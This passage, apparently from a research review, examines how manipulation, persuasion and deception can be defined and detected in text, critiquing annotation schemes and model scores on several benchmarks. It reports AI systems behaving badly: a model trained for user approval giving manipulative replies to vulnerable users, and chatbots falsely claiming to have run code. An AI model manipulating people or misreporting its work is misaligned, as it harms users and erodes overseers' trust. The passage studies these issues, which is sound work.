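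The **effect**, as with persuasion, is in the reader, not the text. A reply of "Booked!" is some evidence, but the customer may have decided the night before. Smith and colleagues measured effects by asking people about their beliefs before and after the conversation. Some participants used an interface that highlighted manipulative phrases and named the tactic and hidden aim behind them. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of participants without it. (The warnings that failed in the co-writing experiments came before or after the writing, not during it.) Such an experiment measures the average effect on a group, but it can't show what any one participant would have believed if the chatbot had said something else.

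**Harm** can't be judged without facts from outside the text and a standard for what counts as harm. The customer may lose money she can't spare, or she may have the best week of her year. Some writers also count process harm, which is done by the way a person is influenced, whatever the outcome. On that view, the seller wronged the anxious customer even if she loved the trip. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures a model's "propensity", which concerns the manipulative process, and its "efficacy", which concerns changes in what people believe and do.

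| Feature | Single message | Whole conversation | Outside facts | Never settled by a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the claims | Only if they contradict each other or common knowledge | Sometimes, through contradictions | Yes, if the claims are precise | Claims too vague to check |
| Hidden aim | No | If it slips out | Often, from contracts or instructions | Aims that nobody wrote down |
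| Intention | Only if the sender states it | Clues, such as when a tactic appears | Stronger clues, such as private messages | The intention itself, which observers have to infer |
| Target's weaknesses | Rarely | If the target mentions them | Yes, from a customer profile | Whether the weakness made the difference |
| Freedom to refuse | Explicit threats | Whether the sender accepts a refusal | Whether the target has alternatives | How trapped the target felt |
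| Effect | No | Reports of a decision or a change of mind | The average effect, from an experiment | What this person would otherwise have done |
| Harm | Rarely | Complaints or regret | Losses and later outcomes | What should count as harm |

The definitions that best withstand counterexamples tend to rely on the features that are hardest to see in a text. Noggle's account depends on what the influencer believes, and Klenk's on why the influencer chose a method. A definition based on threats and false statements would be much easier to apply, but it would miss the seller who rushed the anxious customer.

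### The smallest possible error

Facts missing from the text limit how accurate any text-only classifier can be. Suppose a share q of all messages with exactly the same wording are manipulative. The classifier can't distinguish these from the honest ones. If it labels all the messages manipulative, it is wrong about the honest share, 1 − q. If it labels none manipulative, it is wrong about the share q.

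Guessing doesn't help. If the classifier flags a share r of the copies at random, its expected error is

error = r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q

This is a weighted average of 1 − q and q, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error.

If q is 0.6, a classifier does best by flagging every copy, which makes it wrong 40% of the time. Flagging a random 60% of copies to match the true share would make it wrong 48% of the time. A larger model or more training data would not reduce the error rate below 40%, because the information that separates the copies isn't in the text.

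Context lowers the limit by splitting the identical messages into groups. Suppose 600 of 1,000 copies are manipulative. In 350 of these, the seller lies about the number of places, and in the other 250 the claims are true but the seller wants to rush an anxious customer. The other 400 copies are honest, and their claims are true. Of the 650 copies with true claims, 240 go to customers who have mentioned their fear of missing out, and 200 of those are manipulative.

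| What the classifier sees | Best rule | Errors in 1,000 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Flag everything | 400 honest messages flagged | 40% |
| The text and the booking records | Flag the 350 false messages | 250 manipulative messages missed | 25% |
| The text, the records and the earlier conversation | Also flag true messages to customers who mentioned their fear | 40 honest messages flagged, 50 manipulative ones missed | 9% |

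The last 90 errors remain because some sellers had good reasons to mention the two places to an anxious customer, while others exploited a fear they had learned about elsewhere. Only evidence about the sellers' reasons would separate these cases.

Extra context can't make the best possible rule less accurate, since the rule doesn't have to use it, but it doesn't always make the rule more accurate. If the classifier were given each customer's age, and manipulative messages were the majority in every age group, the best rule would still be to flag every message, and the error would stay at 40%.

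These figures are for one ambiguous message. The limit for a whole dataset is the average of the limits for its texts, so it can be low if most texts are clear. If one message in ten were as ambiguous as this one and the rest were completely unambiguous, the overall limit would be 4%.

The calculation also assumes that the answer key reflects the full facts. If the annotators saw only the text and were consistent, they would give every copy the same label, and a classifier could match their key perfectly. But that score would show only how well the classifier predicts the annotators' impression of the wording, and the classifier would still be wrong about at least 40% of the sellers.

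### Changing the label or adding context

One response is to label techniques instead of intentions. "Only two places are left" is a scarcity appeal in all four situations, and an annotator can see that without knowing anything about the seller. Smith and colleagues' interface uses a list of 17 tactics, including scarcity, flattery and appeals to authority. This approach largely removes the limit, because identical texts get identical labels. But the label no longer separates the helpful seller from the liar. Bassi and colleagues similarly object that methods that learn persuasive wording from examples have no criterion for telling fair discussion from deception.

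Researchers can also label a message by how a reader would take it. Annotators then judge whether an ordinary customer would feel rushed or misled, whatever the seller intended. This suits a tool that warns people about pressure, since the warning can be useful even when the seller means well. It works badly for messages aimed at one person's vulnerability. "Your mother would have loved this trip" sounds kind to most readers, but the seller may know that the customer lost her mother last month and is not thinking clearly.

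The third option is to keep the original question and supply more context. Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What People Choose Not to Say*, show how much this can matter. They collected 29,480 clips of up to 12 seconds from films and from games of Werewolf, in which players conceal their roles. Each clip has one of six labels, such as full disclosure, withholding, fabrication or evasion. In one clip, from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, Becky tells Rawdon that she has something to sell. Only the rest of the story shows that she is hiding what it is.

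A system of language models assigned the labels using the complete video and a separate source such as the screenplay. Two graduate students then labelled 100 of the clips using the same evidence. They agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 and with the system at 0.82. Their labels matched the system's with an F1 of 0.84, whereas the best model given only the clip reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.39, even after training. The models and methods also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to context alone. But the best clip-only model's mistakes are consistent with an effect of context, since its F1 was 0.66 for evasion and only 0.26 for withholding. A viewer can often see from the conversation that a speaker hasn't answered a question, but can't tell that the speaker has left out a fact without knowing that fact.

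Fogliato and colleagues combine two of these responses. They define deception without reference to intent, as misrepresenting something important, judged against a fixed set of facts, documents and tool outputs. For example, a chatbot that says it ran some code has misrepresented its work if the record shows that no code ran, regardless of what caused the claim.

This context removes much of the uncertainty about what happened, but judges can still disagree about how bad it has to be to count as deception. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7, judged the same 120 conversations and found deception at almost the same rate, in 18% and 20% of them. But of the 36 conversations that at least one model flagged, both flagged only 10, for a kappa of about 0.30. GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual lapses, while Opus-4.7 more often flagged small concessions to a user who kept pushing. Telling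 GPT-5.5 to flag only unambiguous evidence cut the share it flagged to below 10%.

### When a language model writes the message

A human seller has intentions, even if they are hard to discover. If the company replaces the seller with a chatbot, there may be no intention to find. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs and goals, and the company may never have asked for a chatbot that rushes customers.

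Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, propose four questions to ask instead of relying on an ordinary idea of intention:

- **Incentives:** does the system's training reward it for changing people in a certain way? If the company trains the chatbot on completed bookings, anything that rushes customers into booking earns a reward.
- **Intent:** does the system behave as if it were planning how its behaviour will affect some objective? This doesn't require humanlike thought.
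- **Covertness:** are people unaware of how the system is trying to change them?
- **Harm:** does the change leave them worse off?

One definition calls a system manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, intentionally and covertly. A single message can't show any of these three features, because incentives depend on how a company trained its chatbot, intent on how the chatbot's behaviour varies across situations, and covertness on what customers understand about how it influences them.

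An incentive can lead to manipulation that no designer wanted. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described taking a safety-trained model and training it further to earn a thumbs-up from users. Its ratings rose, but on rare occasions it gave manipulative replies to vulnerable users, such as one whose stored profile mentioned a methamphetamine addiction. Someone who read only the developers' instructions would have found nothing suspicious.

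A test based on incentives alone would be too broad, because a system might never act on its incentives, or might influence people by accident. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore defends keeping intent in the definition, to separate a systematic pattern from chance effects. The paper accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. A test for covertness would miss a chatbot that openly tells customers how sad it will be if they don't book.

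Tarsney goes further and leaves mental states out of his definition altogether. He counts a statement by an AI system as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Suppose the anxious customer books because of the chatbot's message. The message was manipulative only if she would have waited after learning about next month's trip and sleeping on it.

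Researchers can roughly carry out this test by giving people the information and the time and seeing what they choose. The test also relies on the customer's own standards, so nobody else has to decide what is good for her. But a detector built on Tarsney's definition would flag some honest answers. A beginner who asks how many places are left, gets a true answer and books too quickly has also moved away from the choice she would endorse. Tarsney accepts stricter standards for AI than for people, partly because AI systems can produce personalised messages on a huge scale.

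Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, raises a related objection about deception. Suppose a model has learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists, tells a user so, and links to a forum post as proof. The user forms a false belief that she would drop if she had all the information, so the statement is deceptive on Tarsney's definition, but Thormann thinks it is an honest error. A chatbot that reads an outdated booking record and reports two places makes the same kind of error.

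Thormann proposes instead to look inside the system for states that function like beliefs and desires, even if they are much simpler than human ones. On this account, a system strategically deceives someone if it causes them to hold a false belief, represents that belief as false, and causes the belief because of an internal state that functions like a desire for the person to hold it. Researchers already train small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, but whether probes detect anything like a belief is contested. Thormann still favors looking inside because skilled deception may look exactly like honesty from the outside, which is again the problem of identical texts.

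The two definitions suit different purposes. The customer loses her money either way, which is a reason to base a tool that protects her on Tarsney's definition, so that it also catches the outdated record. A developer needs Thormann's distinction to tell whether the chatbot will still mislead people once the record is corrected. Thormann's definition would also miss some of the manipulation in the booking example, since a customer can panic because only two places are left without believing anything false.

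Defining deception by its function is a middle course between defining it by effects and by inner states. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) argues that humans, like animals and plants, can deceive without intending to, and that human behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, also draws on research into animal signals, and defines AI deception as causing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system. The outdated booking record would then be an error, since its function isn't to mislead customers. A false "two places left" message would be deceptive if it survived in training because it sold trips. Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies the indifference view to generative AI on similar grounds. To apply any of these accounts, an investigator needs to know why the system produces the message,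 and so must examine its training, its instructions or the trials that shaped it.

Some of this evidence is easier to get from a machine than from a person. Tarsney proposes that anyone who publishes AI-generated content should disclose the model, the prompt and the unedited output. If the prompt included the instruction "create urgency", a reader would know the aim. The prompt would not reveal a tendency the model acquired in training, as in Carroll's experiment, but investigators can look for such tendencies by running the same conversation many times, which they can't do with a human seller. They could give the chatbot 1,000 simulated customers who differ only in whether they have mentioned a fear of missing out. If it brought up the two remaining places with 90% of the customers who mentioned the fear and 30% of the others, it would be responding to the fear, even though every copy of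 the message was true and worded the same way.

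## Labelling influence techniques without calling them persuasion or manipulation

Most collections of text lack the prompts, private messages or simulated customers that could reveal why someone wrote a message. Many researchers therefore ignore intentions and label only what a reader can see. Some label whether a text is persuasive, in a broad sense that includes manipulation. Others label the influence technique, such as flattery or an appeal to fear, without classifying it as persuasion or manipulation.

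### One broad label

In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) define persuasion as an umbrella term for attempts to influence what people believe, feel, intend or do. They list propaganda, advising and educating among the words for it, so a teacher who explains vaccination and a state broadcaster that praises a war could both fall under the term. They aim to measure persuasive language, a style of writing that uses rhetorical devices to influence the reader, whether or not it succeeds.

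They collected short texts from five sources: news articles containing propaganda, clickbait, US presidential debates, Change My View, and conversations in which one person asks another to give to charity. Language models rewrote each text to sound more persuasive or less. Three annotators then judged which version in each of the 2,697 pairs used more persuasive language, and whether the difference was marginal, moderate or heavy. Comparing two texts is easier than deciding whether a single text counts as persuasive, and the annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. That figure somewhat overstates their agreement, because the team had a batch annotated again if two annotators' kappa was 0.2 or lower, or if someone failed the attention checks. It replaced 15.9% of the annotations this way.

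The annotators mostly agreed that an original text was more persuasive than a version a model had toned down. But when a model was instructed to make a Change My View post more persuasive, they chose its version no more often than chance would predict. Pauli and colleagues suspect that the jargon in these posts made the task harder for both the models and the annotators. Another possible reason is that extra rhetoric does little to make a careful argument more persuasive.

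Scores of this kind are useful for comparing writers. The team trained a model to predict the annotators' ratings and used it to test Llama 3 in different roles. When told only to paraphrase, Llama 3 used much more persuasive language as a tabloid journalist than as a journalist for a scientific magazine. The score doesn't show whether the tabloid version was unfair or untrue.

A newer benchmark, Persuaficial, labels texts only as persuasive or not. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) takes its human-written texts from three collections: news articles labelled for persuasion techniques, posts by diplomats and governments labelled for propaganda, and Change My View. State propaganda and good-faith argument therefore both receive the label "persuasive".

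Four language models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) rewrote the persuasive texts in four ways: paraphrasing them, making the persuasion subtler, making it stronger, and writing a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary. This produced about 65,000 texts in six languages. The same models then tried to tell persuasive texts from non-persuasive ones.

In English, the detectors' F1 scores were on average only 0.67% lower on paraphrases than on the human originals. Strengthening the persuasion raised F1 by 5.33%, and free writing raised it by 9.75%, but making the persuasion subtler lowered it by 20.42%. GPT-4.1 Mini had the largest drop, and its F1 on the news texts fell from 0.74 to 0.40. Since paraphrasing made so little difference, the drop was probably caused by the subtlety rather than by machine rewording. The other five languages showed the same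 pattern.

The detectors seem to react to open signs of persuasion. The stronger versions contained more comparatives and superlatives, such as "faster" and "best". The subtler ones used "might" more often and relied more on plain statements than on exclamations or rhetorical questions. Softer wording may or may not make a text more manipulative. A writer who changes "We must ban these cars now!" to "It might be time to rethink these cars" may be hiding a firm aim, or may be describing an uncertain case more fairly. The benchmark counts both versions as persuasive.

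Half of the texts in each test are persuasive, so a program that always answers "persuasive" would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and a baseline F1 of about 0.67. The four detectors did no better on the human Change My View texts, where they scored between 0.62 and 0.67. This would be unsurprising if the "non-persuasive" examples there are replies that failed to change anyone's mind, since their writers were also trying to persuade. The subtle rewriting lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score the least, but that may have been because it was more likely to label any text persuasive.

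### Fifty-eight techniques

The SITT taxonomy is much more detailed, with 58 techniques. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues start from the distinction between social influence, persuasion and manipulation, but their labels don't include these categories. Annotators mark which techniques a dialogue contains, without having to decide whether it is persuasion or manipulation.

Most of the techniques come from a review of experiments by the psychologists Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb. The team added the framing effect and four techniques based on Cialdini's principles. It chose techniques that can occur in text and that a language model might be able to detect. Nine experts then sorted the techniques into nine categories by how they work.

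Some of the examples are honest. The one for "authority of person or science" is "Scientists confirm that the greenhouse effect is a serious threat to life on Earth." In another, a dietitian tells a client that giving up chocolate is hard because it is delicious, but that doing so will help to prevent diabetes. The dietitian's example illustrates "validation–persuasion", which belongs to a category for biased presentation of information, though the advice is not obviously biased.

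Other examples could be either persuasion or manipulation. In the "low ball" technique, someone wins agreement to an attractive offer and then makes the offer worse. For example, a colleague asks for five minutes of help with a project, but the help takes much longer. The colleague may have lied or misjudged the work.

The team's wording switches between the categories. In the Polish instructions, the team first asks annotators whether a text contains "social influence (persuasion or manipulation)", and then which "manipulation techniques" it contains. GPT-4o sorted the dialogues before the annotators saw them, using a category called "manipulating the context". In the final test, the team called the same category "modifying the context".

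The 58 techniques would be hard to sort into persuasion and manipulation afterwards, because the same technique can be used for either. Appealing to a friend's guilt may not be manipulation if the friend has a good reason to feel guilty, and appealing to scientific authority may not be legitimate persuasion if a salesperson cites a scientist who knows nothing about the product.

### How the SITT answer key was made

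The dataset has 746 dialogues. The team took 488 of them, almost two-thirds, from MentalManip, a dataset about manipulation in conversations, and 99 from a collection of persuasive dialogues. GPT-4o wrote the other 159 to illustrate particular techniques.

A language model translated the existing dialogues into Polish, with instructions to make any persuasion or manipulation "much more prominent". This probably made the test easier, since Modzelewski and colleagues found that detectors do better when persuasion is stronger. The scores may therefore be higher than the same models would get on the original dialogues.

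GPT-4o then predicted which categories each dialogue contained, and the team used those predictions to assign annotators. The 11 annotators were graduate students and professionals with expertise in influence techniques. Each specialised in two categories and labelled techniques only within those, though they could also tick any other category they noticed. If GPT-4o missed a category and no specialist in it saw the dialogue, that category's techniques would be missing from the answer key, and a model that correctly identified them would lose points.

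The key combines the labels of all the annotators, so one person's opinion may be enough to add a label. Three experts checked at least 10% of each annotator's work and found that between 73% and 100% of it fitted the definitions. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent annotators, because a checker may accept a label they wouldn't have thought of, and checking existing labels doesn't reveal missing ones. The team held no session to settle doubts about the definitions, because it regarded the work as a pilot study.

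### How accurate were the models?

Five language models from 2024 and 2025 labelled each dialogue in two steps, first with categories and then with techniques from within those categories. A model that missed a category therefore also missed its techniques. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the Polish dialogues, with a micro-averaged F1 of 0.45 for categories and 0.31 for techniques. PLLuM, a model made for Polish, scored lowest, with 0.14 and 0.04.

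The table gives Claude's results for each category in Polish. The last column shows the F1 a program would get by giving every dialogue that label, calculated from how common the category is.

| Category | Example technique | Share of dialogues | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Calling someone the head of the family | 42% | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
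| Context | Asking a favour months in advance | 34% | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Information | Validation–persuasion | 49% | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Social norms | "Everyone knows it" | 21% | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Reciprocity | A small favour before a request | 12% | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Emotions | Guilt | 77% | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Liking | Flattery | 22% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
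| Authority | Citing scientists | 12% | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Consistency | Low ball | 31% | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

A program that gave all nine labels to every dialogue would have an overall F1 of about 0.50, higher than any of the five models scored. Two-thirds of its labels would be wrong, too many for practical use, but its higher score reflects how common the categories are in this dataset and how often the models missed them.

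Context was the hardest category, with a mean F1 of 0.07 across the models. When Claude applied this label, it was right 39% of the time, only slightly more than the 34% expected from picking dialogues at random. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues suggest that the models lacked information about the situation that people fill in for themselves. For example, asking someone in March to give a talk in November works because November feels far away, but the request doesn't have to mention this.

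In Polish, Claude never correctly identified 11 of the 58 techniques, eight of which belong to the context and consistency categories. Its highest F1 score was 0.80, for asking a favour of someone who has had a day full of pleasant gestures, but only two dialogues contained that technique. Among techniques that occur in at least 100 dialogues, it did best on validation–persuasion, with an F1 of 0.70. That technique follows the pattern "I know this is hard, but", which is easy to recognise from the wording whether or not the advice is honest.

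The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that the models raise few false alarms. It describes them as cautious about flagging influence but "highly accurate" when they do. Claude's overall precision for categories was 0.65, the best of the five, so about a third of its category labels were absent from the answer key. GPT-4o's precision was 0.51 and PLLuM's was 0.23. For individual techniques, more than half of Claude's labels were wrong. Claude's scores for the nine separate categories imply a somewhat better overall precision of about 0.74, but even then about one category label in four would be a false alarm.

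"Highly accurate" best describes Claude's detection of emotional appeals, where its precision was 0.94. But 77% of the dialogues contain an emotional appeal, so flagging dialogues at random would give a precision of about 0.77. Precision would be much lower in ordinary text. Claude's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 17 of the 170 dialogues without an emotional appeal, or 10%. If 50 out of 1,000 everyday messages contained such an appeal and Claude made errors at the same rates, it would find about 24 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 95 of the other 950, for a precision of 0.20.

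The team also suggests that low recall may protect people from excessive control if someone uses these models as monitors. A model that misses two-thirds of all influence does flag fewer people, but this doesn't help those it flags by mistake.

All five models are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do. A newer model would still be scored against the same answer key, which omits some techniques and has labels that may rest on one person's opinion.

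### Techniques in news and politics

Another line of research began with propaganda in news articles. Its early results were modest. In a 2020 competition on detecting propaganda techniques, F1 scores for identifying the technique in a marked passage ranged from 0.18 to 0.62. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, later helped to extend this work to six languages. Its annotation guidelines, by Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023), in *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques*, list 23 persuasion techniques in six groups:

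- attack on reputation, such as name-calling or a charge of hypocrisy
- justification, such as an appeal to authority, popularity or fear
- simplification, such as a false choice between two options
- distraction, such as misrepresenting an opponent's view (a straw man)
- call, such as a slogan or a demand to act now
- manipulative wording, such as loaded language, exaggeration or repetition

This scheme treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion technique, defined by word choice. It classes repeating a phrase as manipulative wording, but not smearing an opponent. This matches none of the main philosophical accounts of manipulation, and someone who searched the data for the word "manipulative" would find an odd selection of passages.

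Under the guidelines, annotators should not check facts or use outside knowledge, and should leave a passage unmarked when in doubt. A true or admirable claim can still contain a technique. One example of an "appeal to time" is Martin Luther King's statement in his 1963 speech that now is the time to end segregation. The phrase "Russian invasion" is an example of loaded language, although it also accurately describes an event.

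Annotators can't properly apply some of the definitions without outside knowledge. Minimisation, for instance, means making something seem smaller than it is. In the guidelines' example, someone accused of fighting with a girl replies that they were just playing. Only people who know what happened could tell whether this reply is minimisation or the truth.

More than 35 people annotated about 1,000 documents, marking about 40,000 passages. Two people labelled each document, and a more experienced annotator merged their labels. Piskorski and colleagues report that the names of the techniques often misled annotators. They tended to mark a passage as "simplification" if it left out relevant information, although the label was meant for certain patterns of argument. The team thinks fact-checkers may be especially prone to this mistake because they are the most likely to notice missing information.

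*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) applies a 25-technique version of the scheme to parliamentary debates in Bulgarian and Polish and Telegram posts in Russian. Annotators marked 7,412 passages in 222 documents. Loaded language was the most common technique, with 1,110 passages, and false equivalence was the least common, with 74.

The annotators had most trouble with techniques that depend on what came earlier in an argument. To spot a straw man, they had to remember what the opponent had really said, perhaps several pages back. To spot a red herring, they had to notice that the speaker had changed the subject without good reason, which is hard in a debate where many topics are connected.

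Language models had similar difficulties. Five of them, including GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.3 70B, had micro-averaged F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.40 when identifying the six broad groups in individual sentences. When the team asked about one group at a time, the best score was 0.56 for attacks on reputation but only 0.28 for distraction. A single sentence can contain an insult, but it rarely shows that someone has changed the subject. The team also trained smaller models on the corpus to identify the exact technique. Their macro-averaged F1 scores were 0.24 in Bulgarian, 0.23 in Polish and 0.07 in Russian, which had much less training data. As with SITT, the language models in these tests are old.

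### Merging the categories on purpose

Some researchers label techniques without classing them as persuasion or manipulation, because they think the same techniques occur in both. Chee, Rubini and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Influence Narratives*, describe persuasion as relying on a sense of mutual benefit and propaganda as serving only the person who spreads it. But on social media anyone can do either, and their intent is often unclear. The team therefore merged Cialdini's principles with 25 propaganda techniques into a codebook of 20 "influence techniques". Social proof, from Cialdini's list, and "bandwagon", from the propaganda lists, became a single label.

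They applied the codebook to widely shared tweets about two attacks in France in October 2020, the murder of the teacher Samuel Paty and a stabbing in Nice. To test its reliability, they had 300 tweets coded twice. The two sets of codes had an average Matthews correlation, a measure similar to kappa, of 0.64. Each of the roughly 7,000 remaining tweets had only one coder.

The codebook omits red herrings and straw men because coders would need outside knowledge to recognise them. This probably improved agreement, since the annotators of the Slavic corpus found these techniques among the hardest. But other labels also require outside knowledge. The codebook's example of a false equivalence is a tweet that compares the "Muslim question" in Europe today with the "Jewish question" of the 19th century. A coder can recognise the comparison from the wording, but has to know some history to judge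 whether the equivalence is false.

Chee and colleagues then grouped the tweets into seven strategies according to which techniques occurred together, and inferred an objective for each strategy, such as instilling fear. They had earlier set intention aside because it was unclear, but this step was meant to uncover it. Combinations of techniques are weak evidence of intention, because a frightened person may write much the same tweet as someone who wants to frighten others.

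They also conclude that some language groups are more "susceptible" to certain strategies. For example, Arabic tweets more often combined fear with unsupported claims. But the team coded only the most retweeted 5% of tweets in each language and didn't compare them with tweets that people ignored. So the results show which techniques popular tweets contained, but not whether those techniques made them popular or changed anyone's mind.

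### What users can conclude from a technique label

Technique labels suit questions about wording. A researcher can use them to compare how often two newspapers use loaded language, or to find every appeal to authority in a debate so that someone can look up the authorities. A teacher could use them to show students how slogans work.

Technique labels are a poor basis for accusing anyone of manipulation. In the Slavic corpus, annotators found at least one technique in 50% of the Bulgarian sentences, 46% of the Polish ones and 59% of the Russian ones. In the study of French attacks, 81% of the coded tweets contained at least one. A program that reported every technique as manipulation would accuse members of parliament in about every second sentence. Researchers chose these texts because they dealt with heated topics, so the shares would be lower in everyday writing, but the labels would still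 apply to honest speakers.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a tool in *Persuasion Index* that scores English texts on 15 dimensions, including evidence and politeness as well as scarcity and propaganda. They warn that the scores don't show whether a claim is true, an inference is valid or an argument is good.

The reason is clear from how the tool works. For many of its features, it counts words and phrases from a fixed list and turns the count into a score:

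score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

Here r is the number of matches per 100 words. An r of 2 gives a score of 0.63, and an r of 8 gives 0.98. The score doesn't depend on whether the words are true or why someone chose them. The "evidence" score, for example, rises when a text contains statistics and named sources, even if they are invented.

Such a score could still be a useful first step. A consumer agency could search thousands of messages for scarcity claims and then check only those against the sellers' booking records.

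## Labelling texts as persuasion or manipulation

Unlike a consumer agency, a forum moderator with thousands of comments a day has no records to check and may just want to know which comments are manipulative. Several research teams have built datasets to train and test programs that identify manipulative text. One team classified each influence technique as persuasion or manipulation in advance, so identifying the technique also determines which label applies. Most others ask annotators directly whether a text is manipulative.

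### Ten techniques with fixed sides

Before labelling comments, Kong, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *SafePersuasion*, divided persuasion in the broad sense into rational persuasion, which they consider safe, and manipulation, which they consider unsafe because it involves process harm. They took both definitions from El-Sayed and colleagues. To turn the definitions into labels, they collected techniques from earlier studies and dropped any that overlapped or seemed too abstract to annotate, such as gaslighting. They also left out misinformation. Ten techniques remained, and the last column of the table shows how many comments in the finished dataset have each label.

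| Side | Technique | What the writer does | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Logical appeal | Supports a claim with reasoning | 723 |
| Rational persuasion | Persuasive inquiry | Asks questions that encourage reflection | 196 |
| Rational persuasion | Empirical evidence | Cites data, statistics or facts | 101 |
| Rational persuasion | Personal disclosure | Shares a story, experience or opinion | 65 |
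| Rational persuasion | Other | | 80 |
| Manipulation | Negative emotional appeal | Evokes guilt, fear, regret or shame | 418 |
| Manipulation | Othering | Sets "us" against "them" | 163 |
| Manipulation | Social conformity | Relies on people's wish to fit in | 33 |
| Manipulation | Scarcity | Creates a sense of shortage or urgency | 18 |
| Manipulation | Authority appeal | Justifies a claim with an authority's name or opinion | 7 |
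| Manipulation | Status quo bias | Relies on people's dislike of change | 3 |
| Manipulation | Other | | 80 |

The new scheme classes negative emotional appeals, othering and social conformity as manipulation because El-Sayed and colleagues describe them as manipulative. It also includes authority, scarcity and status quo bias because earlier studies trace them to mental shortcuts or biases. El-Sayed and colleagues also require that manipulation be likely to damage the person's decision-making, but the new scheme requires only that the text use a mental shortcut or bias.

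Kong and colleagues took comments from Change My View that had 70 to 200 characters and at least five upvotes, and removed profanity and toxic language, which left 18,160 comments. Because manipulation is rare, they used two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, to look for likely examples. The models labelled 5,315 comments as rational persuasion and 1,381 as manipulation. The team drew 900 comments from the persuasion group and 1,100 from the manipulation group for human annotation.

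Two of the paper's authors did the labelling. They began with six rounds of 50 comments, which they labelled separately and then discussed for one to three hours per round. In the last two rounds they chose the same side for 85% to 89% of the comments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 to 0.71. They then divided the remaining 1,700 comments between them. After removing comments that were not persuasive or made no sense without context, they had 1,887 left, of which they had labelled 1,165 as rational persuasion and 722 as manipulation.

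The kappa shows that two people can label new comments in much the same way after spending hours settling their differences, but someone working only from the written definitions might not agree with them. It covers only the choice between persuasion and manipulation, not the technique, and most of the comments were labelled by only one person.

### Citing a competent doctor

The best reason for assigning each technique to either persuasion or manipulation is consistency, since annotators do not have to guess what a Reddit user intended. Naming the technique also makes a warning more useful. Readers who are told that a comment plays on fear, and not just that it is manipulative, can look for the appeal to fear and decide whether the fear is justified. Annotators can also confuse two techniques without changing the persuasion or manipulation label, as long as both techniques are on the same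 side. For instance, the dataset's example of status quo bias is a comment saying that taxing guns will always be constitutional and that the reader should ask a lawyer. This looks more like an appeal to authority, but both techniques count as manipulation.

The drawback is that the same technique can be fair or unfair, as SITT's examples show. Suppose someone in a discussion of painkillers writes, "My doctor told me not to take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets, so ask yours first." The comment justifies a claim with a doctor's opinion, so it counts as manipulation, although most readers have good reason to trust a competent doctor on this subject. It is also a personal story, which would make it rational persuasion. Annotators are instructed to choose the most prominent technique, so the label depends on whether they notice the doctor or the story first.

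The scheme can also apply the rational label too broadly. "My grandfather smoked all his life and lived to 95" counts as rational persuasion because it is a personal disclosure, but it is very weak evidence that smoking is safe. An invented statistic counts as empirical evidence unless the annotator knows it is false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* uses a stricter definition, in which rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. That definition would exclude a lobbyist who posts a real statistic while posing as an ordinary user, although SafePersuasion would label the post as rational.

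Kong and colleagues could reply that the definition of an authority appeal mentions people's tendency to believe authority figures, so an annotator could reserve the label for comments that exploit this tendency and treat a sensible citation as evidence. This may be why only seven comments have the label, although comments this short may rarely cite anyone anyway. But the annotator would then be judging whether each citation is fair, which removes most of the consistency that justified fixed sides.

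Authority appeals are so rare that the decision about how to label appeals to fear, guilt, regret and shame affects the dataset far more. Negative emotional appeals make up 58% of the manipulative comments, and othering another 23%. A model's score therefore depends mostly on how well it recognises unpleasant emotions and hostility between groups. A comment that frightens smokers with accurate facts about lung cancer could count as manipulation, and so could one that makes someone feel guilty about a real wrong.

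The annotators also labelled each comment without the rest of the discussion. In the example of othering, the writer says that some people have no job or home when they are released, and are then more likely to harm themselves or society. This could be a warning about dangerous outsiders or an argument for helping former prisoners. In the example of social conformity, the writer says that most young women in Germany shave and that those who don't are often ridiculed. The writer might be pressuring women to shave, or answering someone who asked what is normal there.

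### Model scores on SafePersuasion

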